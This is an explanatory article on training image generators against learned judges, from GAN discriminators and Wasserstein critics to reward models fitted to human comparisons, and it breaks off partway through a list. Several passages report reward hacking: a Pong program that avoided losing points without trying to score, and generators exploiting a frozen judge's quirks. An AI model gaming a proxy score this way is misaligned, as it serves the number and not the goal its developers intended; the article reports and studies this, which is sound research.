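# Training image generators against learned judges of realism, and how the judge departs from the goal

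## Why learned judges replaced people in training

An image generator is a computer program that turns random noise, often together with a written description called a prompt, into a picture. At first it outputs meaningless speckle, and its developers adjust its internal numbers, round after round, until the pictures look like photographs. In each round, they need a signal of whether the pictures improved. People could supply that signal, but training can run through tens of millions of pictures, so developers often have a second program, the judge, score them instead. It is called a learned judge because it, like the generator, learns its standard from examples.

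The two main kinds of judge are discriminators, which learn to tell real images from generated ones, and reward models, which learn from people's ratings or comparisons to predict how people would rate a new picture. A generator and a discriminator trained in alternation against each other form a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Ian Goodfellow, who invented GANs in 2014, told Bauman (2025), in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, that simpler methods have since overtaken them, though adversarial training is still a component of many image systems. Many current generators are diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps. Reward models are also still used. *Wan-Image* (2026) describes a recent generator with a late training stage based on human preference data and reward models.

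The generated images should be realistic, varied and new, but a generator can achieve any two of these without the third. One that stored its training photographs and returned them in random order would produce realistic, varied images but no new ones, a fault called memorisation. One that produced only a few kinds of convincing picture would lack variety, a fault called mode collapse. One that produced colourful static would be varied and new but not realistic. The images need to be new only in a modest sense. MIT Technology Review's *The GANfather* (2018) gives the example of a GAN trained on dog photographs, which can produce a dog with a different pattern of spots but not an entirely new animal. The goal requires only the first kind of novelty.

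A judge's score is a proxy reward, a number that training raises as a stand-in for the goal. Reward hacking occurs when training raises that number in ways that do not serve the goal or that harm it.

### How a score changes a generator

A generator has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In each training step, the generator makes a small batch of new images and the judge scores them. The computer then calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the average score, and how steeply. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. Finally, the computer moves each parameter a tiny distance in the direction that raises the score.

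The calculation runs backwards from the score, through the judge to the pixels, then through the generator to its parameters. It works because a neural network is a formula built from pieces that calculus can handle. A colour image 64 pixels on a side consists of 12,288 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel), and a network judge yields a slope for every one. A person who calls the same image fake gives a verdict but no slopes, and this difference matters about as much as speed.

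### The discriminator did not replace human raters

The history of reward models is roughly that people scored the pictures, proved too slow and were replaced by networks. The discriminator did not come about this way.

In 2014, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues proposed a learned judge, the discriminator, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. They wanted to avoid a mathematical obstacle, and their argument does not involve the slowness of human raters. The standard way to fit a generative model was maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training images as probable as possible. This requires the model to assign each image a probability, and in several of the leading model families that meant dividing by a sum over every possible image. For colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour value, the number of possible images has nearly 30,000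 digits. Researchers had to approximate such sums, often badly. A discriminator removes the need for them, because the generator can learn from a classifier's outputs without computing an image's probability. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with each side's progress forcing the other to improve.

Goodfellow's recollection of the night he had the idea fits this. He told Bauman that fellow students in a Montreal bar wanted to check a generator's photos against real ones by comparing average brightness, then correlations between pairs of pixels, then products over all triplets. He pointed out that no graphics card had enough memory for this. (In the interview he says a thousand pixels give about a million triplets; the correct figure is closer to 166 million.) He proposed replacing these hand-chosen statistics with a network,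 the discriminator, that would learn a thousand or so features worth checking. MIT Technology Review had told much the same story seven years earlier, though its version probably also goes back to Goodfellow.

### The price of a human answer

Researchers developed reward models, which predict human judgments, because asking people for every judgment was too expensive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, to train programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Such programs need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and the researchers judged it "prohibitively expensive" to have a person supply the reward throughout. Instead, they asked people to compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long, trained a network to predict the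 answers, and used its predictions as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions, and the researchers estimated that their method reduced human involvement about a thousandfold. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and 5,000 answers took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing.

In *Improving image generative models with human interactions*, Lampinen, So and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to images, using simulated users instead of real ones. They wrote that the obvious approach, showing the generator's images to users at each training step, is "far too slow".

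Figures from Lampinen and colleagues show how slow human judging would be. They first trained their generator as an ordinary GAN for 1.1 million steps. If each step used 64 images, a common batch size, the run produced about 70 million images. One person looking at each for one second, without sleep, would need a little over two years. At the three to five seconds that Christiano's contractors took for a comparison, it would take seven to eleven years. Lampinen and colleagues later tuned the generator towards predicted user reactions for only 50,000 steps, but on the same assumption that still comes to 3.2 million images, or 37 days of continuous viewing at one second each. They budgeted just 1,000 distinct images, each shown 1,000 times, for the data behind those predictions.

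The main obstacle is delay, because each training step has to wait for the answers from the previous one. If collecting each batch of answers takes a minute, 1.1 million steps take two years however many people are on call. Sixty-four people working at once could in principle get through two years of viewing in under two weeks, but they would still have to wait between steps. The viewing itself would cost around $140,000 at the wage Christiano and colleagues assumed, which a large company could easily afford.

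Since then researchers have cut the number of human answers needed. *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a reward model typically needs more than 100,000 training examples. An earlier method called D3PO skipped the reward model and used 5,000 to 10,000 live human judgements per task. HERO handled several tasks, including counting objects correctly, with about 500. In each round a person sorts a batch of images into good and bad and picks the best one. A small network learns from those choices, and each image's reward is its similarity to the best image in that network's internal representation. *RewardHarness* (2026) describes an evaluator that starts from about 100 human preference examples instead of the usual 100,000 or so. With both HERO and RewardHarness, the generator still learns from a computed score, not directly from a person's answers.

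In *Replace the reward model with real humans*, Rapidata advertises live rankings by crowds of people as a direct substitute for a reward model, and concedes that human feedback used to be too slow for continuous training. VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days* reports that feedback cycles fall from weeks or months to "hours or even minutes", but this is the company's claim about its own product. Even if it is true, waiting a minute for feedback on each batch would take about 35 days over 50,000 steps, so the service suits short fine-tuning runs much better than training from scratch.

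### HumanGAN: people as the discriminator

*HumanGAN* (Fujii, Saito and colleagues, 2019) trained a generator of speech sounds with paid listeners in place of the discriminator, which was affordable because the problem was small. The motive was that people accept as human many voices that no human produced, such as processed or synthesised ones, while a discriminator trained to separate real recordings from everything else will reject some of them. When 96 listeners rated sounds from across the generator's range, the region they found natural was wider than the region that real voices occupied.

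The difficulty was the missing slopes, since a listener's opinion is not a formula. Fujii and colleagues estimated the slopes by nudging. They took a generated sound $x$, drew a small random change $\Delta x$, and played a listener two versions, $x + \Delta x$ and $x - \Delta x$. The listener said on a five-point scale which sounded more natural, and the researchers converted the reply into a number $\Delta D$ between $-1$ and $1$. After $R$ such nudges of typical size $\sigma$, the estimated gradient is

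$$\frac{1}{2\sigma R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \Delta D^{(r)}\,\Delta x^{(r)}$$

Each small change to the sound is weighted by how much the listener preferred it, with a negative weight if the listener preferred the opposite change. The weighted average points roughly towards more natural sound, and the chain rule is then used to adjust the generator in that direction.

The experiment needed 2,000 answers, one for each of five nudges to 100 sounds at each of four training steps. Naturalness ratings rose over the four steps, both for the random inputs used in training and for new ones. But the task was limited to one Japanese vowel, with each sound reduced to two numbers, and the generator was a network with a few dozen parameters. Fujii and colleagues also redrew the network's random starting values until its first outputs covered regions that the 96 listeners had rated well. If it had started far from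 anything natural, listeners would have been comparing two equally bad noises, and their answers would not have shown how to improve it.

This method doesn't scale easily to images. Using five nudges for two numbers means two and a half comparisons per number. At that ratio, a single gradient for one 64-by-64-pixel colour image would take about 30,000 comparisons, and each of the other 63 images in the batch would need as many. The ratio is only a rule of thumb, but the number of nudges needed does grow roughly with the count of numbers in the image.

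In follow-up work by the same group, Ueda, Fujii and colleagues (2021) extended the method to two vowels in *HumanACGAN* and reported that the problems of scale and mode collapse remained. In *HumanDiffusion*, Ueda, Takamichi and colleagues (2023) proposed a different method, trained on ratings from 150 listeners. To keep down the cost of comparing it with HumanGAN over 10,000 training steps, they used a network that had learned to predict the listeners' ratings instead of hiring listeners for the HumanGAN run.

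### How a judge's score and the goal come apart

Learned judges replaced people in training because they are faster and provide gradients. A judge's score is still not the same as the goal, and the two can diverge for quite different reasons.

A judge can overrate some images, and training can steer the generator toward them because the gradient follows any increase in the score, whether or not the pictures improve. This danger is characteristic of a fixed judge, one whose parameters do not change while the generator trains against it. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledged the risk of overfitting to the judge's approximation of what users like. Christiano and colleagues observed a similar problem in the game of Pong. When they trained the judge only on comparisons gathered early in training, it captured just part of what mattered in the game, and the program sometimes learned to avoid losing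 points without trying to score any, which led to rallies that repeated the same shots indefinitely. They avoided this by collecting new comparisons as the program's behaviour changed.

Updating the judge has a drawback: the criterion changes. A discriminator scores an image by how much more typical it is of the real data than of the generator's current output. If a certain kind of picture is equally common in both, an ideal discriminator scores it at one half. If the generator later makes that kind nine times as often as it occurs in the real data, the score drops to one tenth, even though the pictures are the same. Lampinen and colleagues froze their model of user reactions for a related reason. They argued that if it were an extra output of the discriminator, its estimates would drift as the discriminator adapted to new images, with no new human data to keep them stable.

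The remaining possibility is that the criterion left out part of the goal from the beginning. In a mild case described by MIT Technology Review, a GAN produced cats with stray letters across them because its training data included captioned cat memes. The discriminator had made no mistake, since the letters were typical of the data. HumanGAN is a more telling case because its judges were people. Its listeners rated how natural each sound was but not how varied the sounds were, so a generator could get the highest possible total by repeating the single best-rated sound. The 2023 follow-up therefore notes that HumanGAN's training has to stop before it converges.

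The original GAN's training score also does not reward novelty. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with networks of unlimited capacity, the contest has one best outcome, in which the generator's images follow the same distribution as the data. The proof concerns the distribution that the photographs come from, but the discriminator is trained only on a finite set of them. If a generator returned photographs from that set at random, even a perfect discriminator could only guess which images were generated. Goodfellow and colleagues addressed copying outside the training score, by printing the nearest training image next to some of their samples so that readers could compare them.

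## Training a generator and its discriminator together

Write $G(z)$ for the image that a GAN's generator $G$ makes from a list of random numbers $z$. Its discriminator $D$ gives each image $x$ a score $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that $x$ is a real photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the pair by repeating a short loop:

1. Draw a batch of random inputs and run the generator on them.
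2. Draw an equally large batch of photographs from the training set.
3. Change the discriminator's parameters slightly, so that its scores rise on the photographs and fall on the generated images.
4. Draw fresh random inputs and, with the discriminator held still, change the generator's parameters slightly so that the scores of its images rise.
5. Go back to step 1.

The procedure allows several discriminator updates for each generator update. Goodfellow and colleagues used one, the cheapest option.

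A single formula, called the minimax objective, covers both updates:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real images and $p_z$ is the distribution of the random inputs. The first term is largest when photographs score 1, and the second is largest when generated images score 0, so step 3 raises $V$. Step 4 lowers $V$ only through the second term, because the generator has no effect on the photographs.

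For step 4, Goodfellow and colleagues recommended raising $\log D(G(z))$ in practice instead of lowering $\log(1-D(G(z)))$. Both versions push the scores up and have the same balance point, but the recommended one gives a stronger signal early in training, when generated images look nothing like photographs and score close to 0. A discriminator usually computes its score by squashing a raw output into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function. Measured against that raw output, the slope of $\log(1-D)$ has size $D$, while the slope of $\log D$ has size $1-D$. For an image that scores 0.001, the slopes are 0.001 and 0.999, so the recommended version's signal is about a thousand times stronger.

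### The ideal discriminator and the theorem

Suppose the generator stays as it is while the discriminator trains until no change can improve it. Write $p_g$ for the distribution of generated images. An image $x$ contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x)+p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to the objective. With $a$ and $b$ for the two frequencies and $y$ for the score, this is $a\log y+b\log(1-y)$. Its slope, $a/y-b/(1-y)$, is zero when $y=a/(a+b)$, so the ideal discriminator is

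$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

Suppose cats on sofas make up 2% of real photographs and 8% of generated ones, and treat all such pictures as interchangeable. An ideal discriminator would give them a score of 0.02/(0.02 + 0.08), or 0.2. If bicycles make up 5% of real photographs and 1% of generated ones, their score would be 0.05/(0.05 + 0.01), or about 0.83. The next updates will tend to make the generator produce fewer cats and more bicycles.

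Substituting $D^*$ into the objective leaves a quantity that depends on the generator alone:

$$C(G)=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g)$$

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are by comparing each with an equal mixture of both. It is zero only if they are identical, and it reaches its maximum, $\log 2$, if they have no images in common. So $C(G)$ is lowest, at $-\log 4$ or about $-1.39$, exactly when $p_g=p_{\text{data}}$, and the discriminator then gives every image a score of one half. When the distributions have no images in common, $C(G)$ is 0 and the discriminator separates real from generated images without error.

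Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this optimum, but under strong conditions. The discriminator has to reach its ideal form at every step, and each generator update has to adjust the distribution $p_g$ directly. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Barnett, 2018) distinguishes this idealised game, in which $G$ and $D$ can be any functions, from the practical one, in which both are networks of fixed size. The guarantee covers only the idealised game. In a real generator, the parameters that affect images of cats also affect images of bicycles, so an update can't make cats less likely without also affecting the bicycles.

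The order of the updates also matters, because the discriminator has to be updated as the generator changes. Barnett proved that the best generator against a frozen discriminator returns a highest-scoring image whatever the random input, which is complete mode collapse.

### What a small discriminator misses

In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) argue that a discriminator with a limited number of parameters can hardly distinguish a generator that produces only a large random sample of real images from one that produces all of them. For any one discriminator, the average score over the sample will be close to the average over all real images. If the sample is large enough, this holds for all discriminators with $p$ parameters at once, because such a network can take only a limited number of meaningfully different forms.

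The sample needs about $p/\epsilon^2$ images, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $\epsilon$ is the largest gap in scores that any discriminator with $p$ parameters could find. Showing the discriminator more photographs doesn't help, because its size is the limit. The sample doesn't have to consist of training photographs, so this failure is separate from memorisation.

The result is less alarming once the numbers are worked out. For a discriminator with a million parameters and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives 100 million images, which is tiny beside the number of possible photographs but far more than the 200,000 faces or three million bedrooms in the datasets GAN researchers were using. The theorem guarantees that this many images is enough to escape detection, but it doesn't establish whether real training ends up with far fewer.

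Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, found evidence that trained generators sometimes produce only a limited variety of images. By the birthday paradox, if a generator can make $N$ equally likely images, a batch of roughly $\sqrt{N}$ will probably contain a repeat. They generated batches of faces with DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, used software to pick out the most similar pairs, and checked those by eye. Batches of about 400 contained a near-duplicate at least half the time, which suggests that the generator could make no more than about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than in the training set. The repeated faces were not copies of training photographs. For a different GAN, trained on small pictures of ten kinds of object, batches of 50 were enough to find near-duplicates among cars and among frogs, which suggests about 2,500 distinct images of each.

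Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes. The estimated number of distinct faces grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This is the pattern one would expect from the theorem, though they called the experiment a crude first test, and it covered only one design and one dataset.

### Why copying is the best solution on paper

The discriminator learns from a finite set of photographs, so it can do no better than chance against a generator that returns those same photographs at random. The formula for the ideal discriminator shows that this would be true even of a perfect discriminator.

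A generator that copies its $n$ training photographs equally often produces each with frequency $1/n$, the same as in the training set. Every image then scores one half, and $C(G)$ reaches $-\log 4$, its best possible value. A generator that has learned the true distribution perfectly produces convincing photographs that nobody ever took. None of them is in the training set, so the ideal score of each is $0/(0+p_g) = 0$, and $C(G)$ is 0, its worst possible value and the same as for a generator that produces static.

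Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that a finite set of real images and a finite set of generated ones will, with probability 1, have no image in common, even if both come from the same distribution. A sufficiently flexible discriminator can therefore always separate them, even with more training photographs. Thanh-Tung and colleagues regard good generated images as mislabelled examples, because training marks them as fake however realistic they are. A discriminator that fits those labels too closely steers the generator towards individual training photographs.

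Copying also represents the real distribution inaccurately. Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, point out that the distance between the real distribution and a list of $n$ samples shrinks only about as fast as $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in an image. A 64×64 colour image has 12,288 values, so halving the distance would take about $2^{12{,}288}$ times as many photographs.

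### Where new images come from

GANs still produce new images because actual training stays far from this ideal. The most important reason is probably the discriminator's limitations. A network that cannot memorise its training photographs cannot give one of them a high score and a very similar new picture a low one, so the new picture also scores well. Yang and E make this point against Arora and colleagues, arguing that the weakness that keeps a discriminator from detecting a lack of variety also keeps it from forcing the generator to copy.

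*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) proves that the set of available discriminators must be rich enough to tell different distributions apart, but small enough that results on the training sample carry over to new images. The second condition applies regardless of the generator's size.

Stopping training in time also matters. Yang and E analysed a simplified GAN, with a freely adjustable distribution in place of the generator and a simple mathematical stand-in for the discriminator. Their bound on the error has two parts. One shrinks with training time $t$, as $1/\sqrt{t}$, while the distribution approaches the real one. The other grows as $t/\sqrt{n}$, as the distribution fits the peculiarities of the $n$ training samples. The best stopping time grows as $n^{1/3}$, and the error bound at that point shrinks as $n^{-1/6}$, so 64 times as much data halves it. If training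 continues indefinitely, the model ends up reproducing the training samples. This behaviour has not been proved for full GANs.

The generator's own design also limits how closely it can copy the training photographs. It is a continuous function, so nearby random inputs give similar images. *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (2020) suggests that even a generator fitted exactly to the training photographs would produce something new for the random inputs in between. This is an intuition rather than a proof, and the images in between need not look realistic. The generator may also be too small to store all its training images. *How good is my GAN?* (2018) compares a 33-megabyte generator with its 50,000 small training images, which take up 150 megabytes uncompressed. The full ImageNet collection, at 128 pixels on a side, takes up 64 gigabytes. Because images compress well, the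 first gap is weaker evidence against copying than the second.

Majhi and Bagchi (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *The Null Is the Hard Part*. They trained small generators on 50 to 50,000 of those same small images and counted near-exact copies among the generators' samples. A diffusion model trained on 100 images produced 483 copies in 500 samples. One trained on 500 images produced 103, and one trained on 5,000 produced none. Thirteen other generators, a mix of GANs and variational autoencoders (an older design trained without a discriminator), produced no copies, even with the smallest training sets.

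A GAN trained on very little data may produce poor samples instead of copying its training examples. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) found that smaller training sets gave worse samples that lay further from the training data. The paper suggests that the discriminator memorises the few real examples and then rejects everything else so easily that its scores no longer help the generator improve.

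Larger GANs do show some tendency to generate images close to their training data. Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection*, found that images from BigGAN, a large GAN from 2018, were closer to the training images than a separate set of real photographs was. They doubted that stopping training early could fully prevent this, because a GAN learns some classes faster than others. Its cars and ships may already be getting too close to the training images while its deer and frogs still need more training.

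Their measurement should be interpreted with some caution. Majhi and Bagchi showed that a generator that concentrates on the most typical images can produce images closer to the training set without any exposure to it, so closeness is weaker evidence of copying than a near-exact match.

### How strong to make the discriminator

The theorem assumes a perfect discriminator at every step, but training on a finite set of photographs often works better without one. Goodfellow and colleagues advised against training the discriminator to completion before each generator update because doing so takes a lot of computation and can cause overfitting to the training set. Thanh-Tung and colleagues also argued that if both networks learn at the same rate and the number of discriminator updates per generator update is fixed, the discriminator cannot stay at its optimum on the training data. They proved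 this only in a linear case, but they think it explains why the usual training method limits overfitting.

An overtrained discriminator causes trouble even before it leads the generator to copy real photographs. If it always scores a real photograph 0.5 higher than a generated image, the average slope between them is 0.5 when the images are 1 unit apart and 50 when they are 0.01 apart. The slope grows without limit as the generated image approaches the photograph, so one such image can outweigh the rest of its batch. Thanh-Tung and colleagues therefore added a gradient penalty, which penalizes steep slopes in the discriminator's score at points between real and generated images.

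### The Wasserstein loss

In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) changed the measure of distance between the real and generated data. They illustrated the problem with the Jensen-Shannon divergence using two parallel vertical lines, one containing the real data and the other the generated data, separated by a horizontal distance $\theta$. Unless $\theta$ is exactly zero, the lines have no point in common and the divergence is $\log 2$, however close they are. Its slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the exact solution, so it can't guide the generator closer to the real data.

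Photographs occupy a very thin region of the space of all possible pixel values, and generated images occupy another. The two regions are unlikely to overlap much, so an ideal discriminator separates them completely and gives the generator no usable gradient.

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth-mover distance, treats each distribution as a pile of earth. It is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. For the two lines it is simply $|\theta|$, which shrinks steadily as they approach. Searching through every way of moving the earth is impractical for images, but the same distance can be written as

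$$W(p_{\text{data}},p_g)=\max_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[f(x)]$$

where $f$ ranges over all functions whose slope never exceeds 1, a restriction called a Lipschitz constraint. A network called the critic plays the part of $f$. It differs from an ordinary discriminator in that its score can be any number, and the objective contains no logarithms. In the example of the lines, the best critic slopes evenly from one line to the other, so the generator gets an equally clear signal at any distance.

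In a Wasserstein GAN, a more thoroughly trained critic gives the generator better gradients, which reverses the advice against making the discriminator too strong. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore updated the critic five times for each generator update. In their tests on bedroom images, the loss also fell as the generated images improved, so it could be used to track progress.

The limit on the critic's slope was hard to enforce. Arjovsky and colleagues forced every critic parameter to stay between $-0.01$ and $0.01$, a method they called "clearly terrible" because it can slow the critic's training or make the gradients vanish. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced this method with a penalty on slopes that differ from 1. But with this penalty, the critic keeps a slope even when the generator already matches the data, so it keeps pushing the generator away from the solution.

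Arjovsky and colleagues argued that a critic trained to its optimum makes mode collapse impossible. Arora and colleagues' result is evidence against a claim that strong, because it also applies to critics of limited size. A practical critic measures a weaker distance than the true Wasserstein distance, and a generator that produces only a small set of images can bring that weaker distance close to zero. The Wasserstein loss also doesn't remove the incentive to copy, because a generator that reproduces the training set is at distance zero from it.

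### Adversarial losses in 2025 and 2026

Training GANs from scratch is still an active, though smaller, line of research. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue that GANs' reputation for instability owes much to outdated designs. Their model, R3GAN, uses a training loss changed in two ways. First, the discriminator compares each generated image with a particular real one, and the loss depends on the difference between the two scores. With the older loss, a generator could succeed by moving all its images just past a single dividing line between real and fake. Second, the new loss penalises steep slopes in the discriminator's score at both real and generated images.

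Huang and colleagues tested the paired loss on stacks of handwritten digits with 1,000 possible combinations. With both penalties, the generator produced all 1,000 combinations under the paired loss and 693 under the older loss. With a penalty on real images alone, training broke down under either loss.

On photographs of faces, R3GAN reached a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a leading GAN of 2020. FID uses the features of an image classifier to compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones, and lower is better. On 64×64-pixel ImageNet images, R3GAN scored 2.09 in a single pass through the network, while a strong diffusion model needed 79 passes to score 2.23. R3GAN's images were slightly less varied than those of many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues had not tested it on larger ImageNet images or on large-scale generation from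 text prompts, which is where most commercial interest lies. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) applies it to images of human embryos, where data are scarce.

Adversarial losses are more often used today to speed up diffusion models, which may run their networks dozens of times to make one picture. In distillation, developers use the original model as a teacher to train a "student" model that makes a picture in one or a few runs. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) surveys methods that use a discriminator for this purpose in image generation, video generation and sharpening low-resolution pictures.

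*NitroFusion2* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. The method adds noise to a reference image and a student image in the same proportion, then passes both through a frozen copy of a pretrained diffusion model. Small trainable networks attached to that copy learn to tell the two images apart, using the same logarithmic objective as the 2014 GAN. The discriminator therefore starts with detailed image features from pretraining, and only the small networks need training.

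The reference images need not be photographs. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) trains a two-step student against pictures from its eight-step teacher instead of outside photographs. "Real" then means typical of the teacher, so training does not push the student to avoid the teacher's faults.

Many developers combine the adversarial loss with another objective. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) adds score distillation, which uses an additional diffusion network to estimate how the student's distribution differs from the teacher's. Li, You and Huang (2026) showed in *ROAD* that a single adversarial loss can be enough. They turned SDXL, a widely used text-to-image model, into a one-step generator with an FID of 11.03, better than that of the many-step original. Their method matched the best FID of a leading rival with about a ninth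 of the computing time.

In their experiments, giving the discriminator more capacity helped only when its design limited its slopes. The discriminator's trainable part began as a convolutional network, which compares neighbouring patches of an image. Doubling that network's size worsened the FID from 19.0 to 21.5. A plain transformer, which can compare any patch with any other, made training collapse. A transformer of about the same size with limits on its slopes lowered the FID to 14.5.

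In a long training run by Li and colleagues, the FID got worse even though the discriminator's margin between real and generated images stayed large and steady. The discriminator received each image as a fixed random mixture of features from a pretrained network. When the researchers swapped in a new random mixture, the margin fell from about 5 to about 0, so the discriminator's ability to separate real from generated images depended on the original mixture. They concluded that the generator had corrected the faults that mixture made prominent and left the rest largely uncorrected. Drawing a new mixture every 5,000 steps prevented the decline.

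## Training a judge from human ratings

A discriminator trained on photographs learns what they look like, but not which pictures people prefer. In 2017, Lampinen and colleagues added a second judge to supply that information. Their generator was a GAN trained on pictures of mountains and coastlines to make landscapes of 64 by 64 pixels. They wanted its images to draw more favourable reactions, which could be star ratings, or clicks and time spent on a web page with the image as its background. They summarised the reactions to each image as a number between 0 and 1, called the positive interaction rate.

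The researchers simulated the users' reactions by calculating a "true" rate for each image with a formula, then adding the random error expected from showing the image 1,000 times. For a true rate of 0.3, that error is typically about 0.015, so the labels on their 1,000 images were fairly precise.

For the judge, they took Inception v2, an image classifier with earlier training on a large photo collection. They replaced its final layer with one that sorted images into 100 bins of predicted rate, which worked better than predicting the rate directly. Then they froze it and trained the generator for 50,000 steps to raise

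$$\mathbb{E}_z[\log D(G(z))]+1000\,\mathbb{E}_z[R(G(z))]$$

where $D$ is the GAN's discriminator and $R$ is the predicted rate. The weight of 1,000 brought the two terms to roughly the same size. The discriminator kept learning throughout, but the rating model stayed separate and frozen so that its estimates would not drift.

### What the simulated ratings showed

Some of the formulas measured colour, such as the share of blue in an image, or red in the left half and green in the right. The others measured how strongly an image activated certain filters, or pattern detectors, in a different classifier called VGG 16. Filters in its early layers respond to edges and colours, and filters in its later layers respond to more complex things such as faces.

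The generator did well with one or two colours, partly through a shortcut. When the target was red on the left and green on the right, it also made the whole image less blue, which raised the rate without putting either colour in its place. Results for targets with three colours barely improved in 50,000 steps. After 500,000 steps, two of the three had improved.

Training mostly failed when the objective was a single filter from one of three later VGG layers, because only 20 to 25% of the simulated rates were above zero, which left the judge little to learn from. Combining 20 filters helped, but the improvement still shrank by about 0.13 standard deviations with each deeper layer. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the judge approximated complex objectives less accurately. Human taste is probably one of the more complex objectives.

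How much the tuning achieved also depended on the starting generator. The spread of rates among the generator's images before tuning explained about half of the variation. When a generator's images all score about the same, the judge has little to learn from and the generator has less room to improve.

In a second round, the researchers retrained the judge on images from the tuned generator and then tuned the generator again. Rates based on an early VGG layer rose further, but by less than in the first round. Many of the rates based on the last layer fell.

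Along with these gains, the tuned generator usually produced fewer kinds of landscape. Lampinen and colleagues had kept the discriminator's term in the objective partly to limit this loss of variety.

They also could not tell whether the images in the VGG results had become better "or just more adversarial", meaning that they exploited quirks of a network without looking any better to a person. They thought images tuned on VGG's score for "magpie" would almost certainly not look more like magpies to people. The colour results were easier to trust because anyone could see that the images had turned blue.

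### Comparing pictures instead of rating them

Later developers trained judges on human judgments, and most collected comparisons. Choosing between two pictures doesn't require raters to share a scale, whereas one person's four stars may be another's three. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), three people scored each image from 1 to 5. All three gave the same score to only about a quarter of the images, though their scores were within one point of each other on about 85%.

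The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, give the standard form. The judge assigns a score $r(x,c)$ to image $x$ for prompt $c$. If $x_w$ is the image a person preferred and $x_l$ the one they rejected, the model's probability for that choice is

$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c)=\sigma\big(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)\big),\qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

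and training minimises the average of $-\log P$ over all the comparisons.

Suppose the judge scores one image 1.2 and another 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or 69%. If the person prefers the first, the loss is $-\log 0.69$, about 0.37, and the update widens the gap slightly. If the person prefers the second, the loss is $-\log 0.31$, about 1.17, and the update narrows the gap, with a gradient a bit more than twice as large. When three people in four prefer the first image, the average loss is lowest at a difference of $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

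The loss depends only on differences between the scores of images for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero, and training does not ensure that a 2 for one prompt means the same as a 2 for another. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) notes that developers nevertheless use these judges to score images one at a time.

A comparison also carries no information about faults that both images share. If both show a hand with six fingers, the judge learns nothing about fingers from the person's choice.

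### The network underneath

Most developers start with a network that already relates pictures to words, most often CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the internet. CLIP turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, which align more closely the better the text fits the image. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, adjusted CLIP so that the alignment was stronger for images that people had chosen, and called the result the Human Preference Score (HPS). Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built their judge, PickScore, in much the same way, and trained it in under an hour on eight graphics processors.

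In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) chose a similar network called BLIP, which mixes the image and text information before a small added network computes the score. On the same comparisons, BLIP predicted 65.1% of people's choices and CLIP 63.0%. Their judge soon began to overfit, so they froze some of BLIP's layers. Training on eight times as much data raised accuracy by only about two percentage points.

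### How well the judges predict people's choices

The oldest of the widely used judges is an aesthetic predictor from LAION, a nonprofit that publishes large image datasets. It is a small network on top of CLIP's image encoder, trained on 1-to-10 ratings of photographs and generated images. It does not take the prompt as input. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model, used it to filter the model's training images.

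The other judges learned from choices between images for the same prompt, which their developers gathered in different ways:

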